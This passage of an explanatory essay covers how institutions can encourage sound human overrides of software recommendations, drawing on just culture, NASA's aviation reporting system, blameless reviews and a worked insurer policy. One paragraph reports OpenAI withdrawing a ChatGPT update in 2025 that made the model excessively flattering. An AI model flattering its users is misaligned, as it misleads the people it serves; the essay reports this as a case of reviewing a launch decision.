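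It would help if the people who need the explanations rated them, as the other forecasters did in Chang's tournament. A developer investigating why the software fails with elderly patients will quickly notice that "clinical judgement" is useless as an explanation. Reviewers can also check a few explanations against the patients' records. If a doctor wrote that a patient had reacted badly to a drug before, the records should mention it.

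### Protecting people who report mistakes

Organisations also need to hear about mistakes that reviewing a sample of files would miss. A just culture is a disciplinary policy that separates honest error from recklessness and protects people who report it. In a version David Marx set out for American hospitals in 2001, managers console someone who makes a slip, coach someone who has drifted into a risky habit, and discipline someone who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk. The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual achieves little.

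Such a policy doesn't automatically protect overrides. A nurse who rejects the software's dose does so on purpose, unlike one who picks up the wrong bottle by mistake, so an investigator who treats the recommendation as a rule may call even a thoughtful override a violation. An employer can prevent this by stating which recommendations are binding, like an airliner's collision-avoidance instructions, and which are advice.

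The best-known protected reporting system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks before. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and it removes the names.

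If the FAA learns of the event in another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for pilots who reported to NASA within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been "inadvertent and not deliberate", and the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

In 1982, a federal appeals court interpreted "inadvertent" narrowly in the case of a captain who had landed an airliner at the wrong airport in Wyoming. It said that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of milk acts inadvertently, but someone who places the cup on the edge of a table does not, even if they don't want it to spill. An override is almost always a purposeful choice, so an employer that copied the FAA's condition would protect people who misread the recommendation but not those who considered it and disagreed.

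Protecting people from punishment seems to bring in more reports. Denmark made reporting by air traffic controllers confidential and largely free of punishment in 2001, and the number of reports rose from about 15 to 980 in the first year. But the increase doesn't show that flying became safer, because voluntary reports reveal what can go wrong without measuring how often it does.

Announcing a just culture is also easier than convincing staff that it exists. A federal health agency reported in 2018 that only 47% of American hospital staff's answers about punishment for mistakes were favourable. Many staff worried that their mistakes would be recorded in their personnel files.

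### Blameless reviews

Software companies adapted just culture for reviews of outages and faulty releases. John Allspaw described the approach at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google's engineers described theirs in a 2016 book. In a blameless review, the people involved explain what they knew at each stage and why their actions seemed sensible. The group then agrees on changes and assigns each one to someone.

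OpenAI published a review in this spirit in May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Before the launch, automated evaluations and a trial with users had given good results, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later wrote that this was the wrong call. It did not name any individual in the review. OpenAI said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and would block a launch over such concerns even if the measurements looked good.

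OpenAI's measurements worked much like a recommendation to launch, and the testers had noticed something the measurements didn't capture. Changing the launch rules probably helps the next tester who has a doubt more than punishing whoever approved the update would. But we can't tell from a public account how a company treats its staff in private, and OpenAI was reviewing a decision to follow the measurements. A harder test of whether it avoids blaming staff would be a case where someone blocked a launch despite good measurements and the company lost a month for no benefit.

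### Does tolerance shelter carelessness?

Careless employees may also claim to have taken an informed risk. In Ederer and Manso's experiment, tolerating failure encouraged carelessness when pay never depended on results. People on a fixed wage spent about 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 seconds for those who earned a share of later profits, and only 55% kept careful records, compared with 82%. Those with a stake in later profits worked just as hard in the first ten rounds, when they earned nothing, apparently because what they learned would be worth money later.

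Punishing every failed override is also a poor way to catch careless people. Suppose 100 overrides fail, 80 of them careful and 20 careless. Punishing all of them penalises four careful decisions for each careless one. A reviewer who read the reasons for each override might recognise 15 of the careless decisions and wrongly condemn 8 of the careful ones, which is still imperfect but much fairer.

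Tolerance of honest failure probably works better where people already take their responsibilities seriously. Speakers at the New York Fed's *2024 Governance and Culture Reform Conference* agreed that financial firms must establish norms of care and ownership before they can develop norms that encourage staff to raise problems. The speakers, who study or manage culture in banks, were giving their opinion rather than reporting test results.

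A more serious objection is that failure may harm people outside the institution. In Manso's model, the employer pays for failed experiments and benefits from successful ones. But a judge's failed override may lead to an assault on a member of the public, and a doctor's may lead to a patient's death. An institution shouldn't encourage experiments on people who haven't agreed to them, even if it would learn something. It can still choose not to punish a judge or doctor whose sound decision went wrong, while compensating the person harmed.

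### A policy for one insurer

Suppose the insurer from the earlier review example covers nursing-home care in the United States. Each month, its software makes 1,000 recommendations about when to stop paying for care, and its case managers overrule 100 of them. The company wants to encourage good overrides without excusing carelessness.

The institution first drops any target for adherence to recommendations or for length of stay. The software logs every recommendation and decision. Each month, case managers write two sentences explaining each override and each of 100 randomly chosen recommendations that they followed. With 100 overrides a month, they write 200 notes, which at two minutes each take less than seven hours across the whole staff.

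Each month a clinician from another office reviews 25 overrides and 25 followed recommendations, chosen at random, without learning how the cases turned out. The reviewer's judgements count equally towards staff pay and promotion whether staff overrode or followed the recommendation. Staff also hold review meetings to discuss what they can learn, and nothing they say there enters their personnel files.

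The insurer experiments only to test suspected flaws in the software. Suppose a case manager thinks the software sends patients who live alone home too early. She proposes a three-month trial in which such patients may stay longer. If the trial achieves nothing, it doesn't count against her. If 24 of 200 such patients return to hospital within a month, compared with 40 of 200 in the same months of the previous year, the insurer changes the software. It also pays her $2,000 if the improvement lasts another six months. Longer stays cost money, but a trial of them exposes patients to less risk than a trial of shorter stays would.

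Discipline remains for inventing facts, changing the inputs to get a different recommendation, hiding harm, or repeatedly deciding without opening the file. A case manager who reports an honest mistake within ten days to an office outside the chain of command faces no penalty for it. Unlike the FAA's waiver, this protection covers deliberate overrides that had a reason behind them. Four invented cases show how the rules would apply:

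| What the case manager did | What happened | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| **Overruled advice to stop paying, because the daughter who cared for the patient was in hospital** | The daughter was home in two days, so the insurer paid for five unnecessary days | Imposes no penalty, and considers adding a question about carers to the software |
| **Overruled advice to stop paying for every patient due to leave on a Friday, without opening the files** | Nobody came to harm | Gives a warning, and disciplines the person if it happens again |
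| **Followed advice to stop paying, after checking the file** | The patient fell at home | Imposes no penalty, and checks the recommendation |
| **Followed advice to stop paying, without opening a file which said the patient couldn't climb the stairs to her flat** | A neighbour helped, and she recovered | Gives the same warning as in the Friday case |

Researchers have tested some parts of this policy, though mostly in other settings:

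| Part of the policy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Tolerating early failure and paying for later success** | A laboratory experiment and a comparison of scientists, neither with machine advice |
| **Judging people on their reasons as well as their results** | A randomised forecasting tournament, without machine advice |
| **Making people answer for checking the machine** | Experiments with automated aids, in which students improved but pilots showed no significant effect |
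| **Protecting people who report mistakes** | More reports in aviation, but no controlled test of whether it makes overrides better |
| **Hiding results from reviewers** | Experiments show that knowing the result biases judgement, but none tests this remedy on overrides |
| **Applying the same discipline whether or not people followed the advice** | No direct test |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination. The insurer could introduce it in half of its offices, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest after a year. If patients whose cases those offices handled stayed longer but returned to hospital and won appeals just as often as other patients, the extra overrides would have cost money without doing much good.
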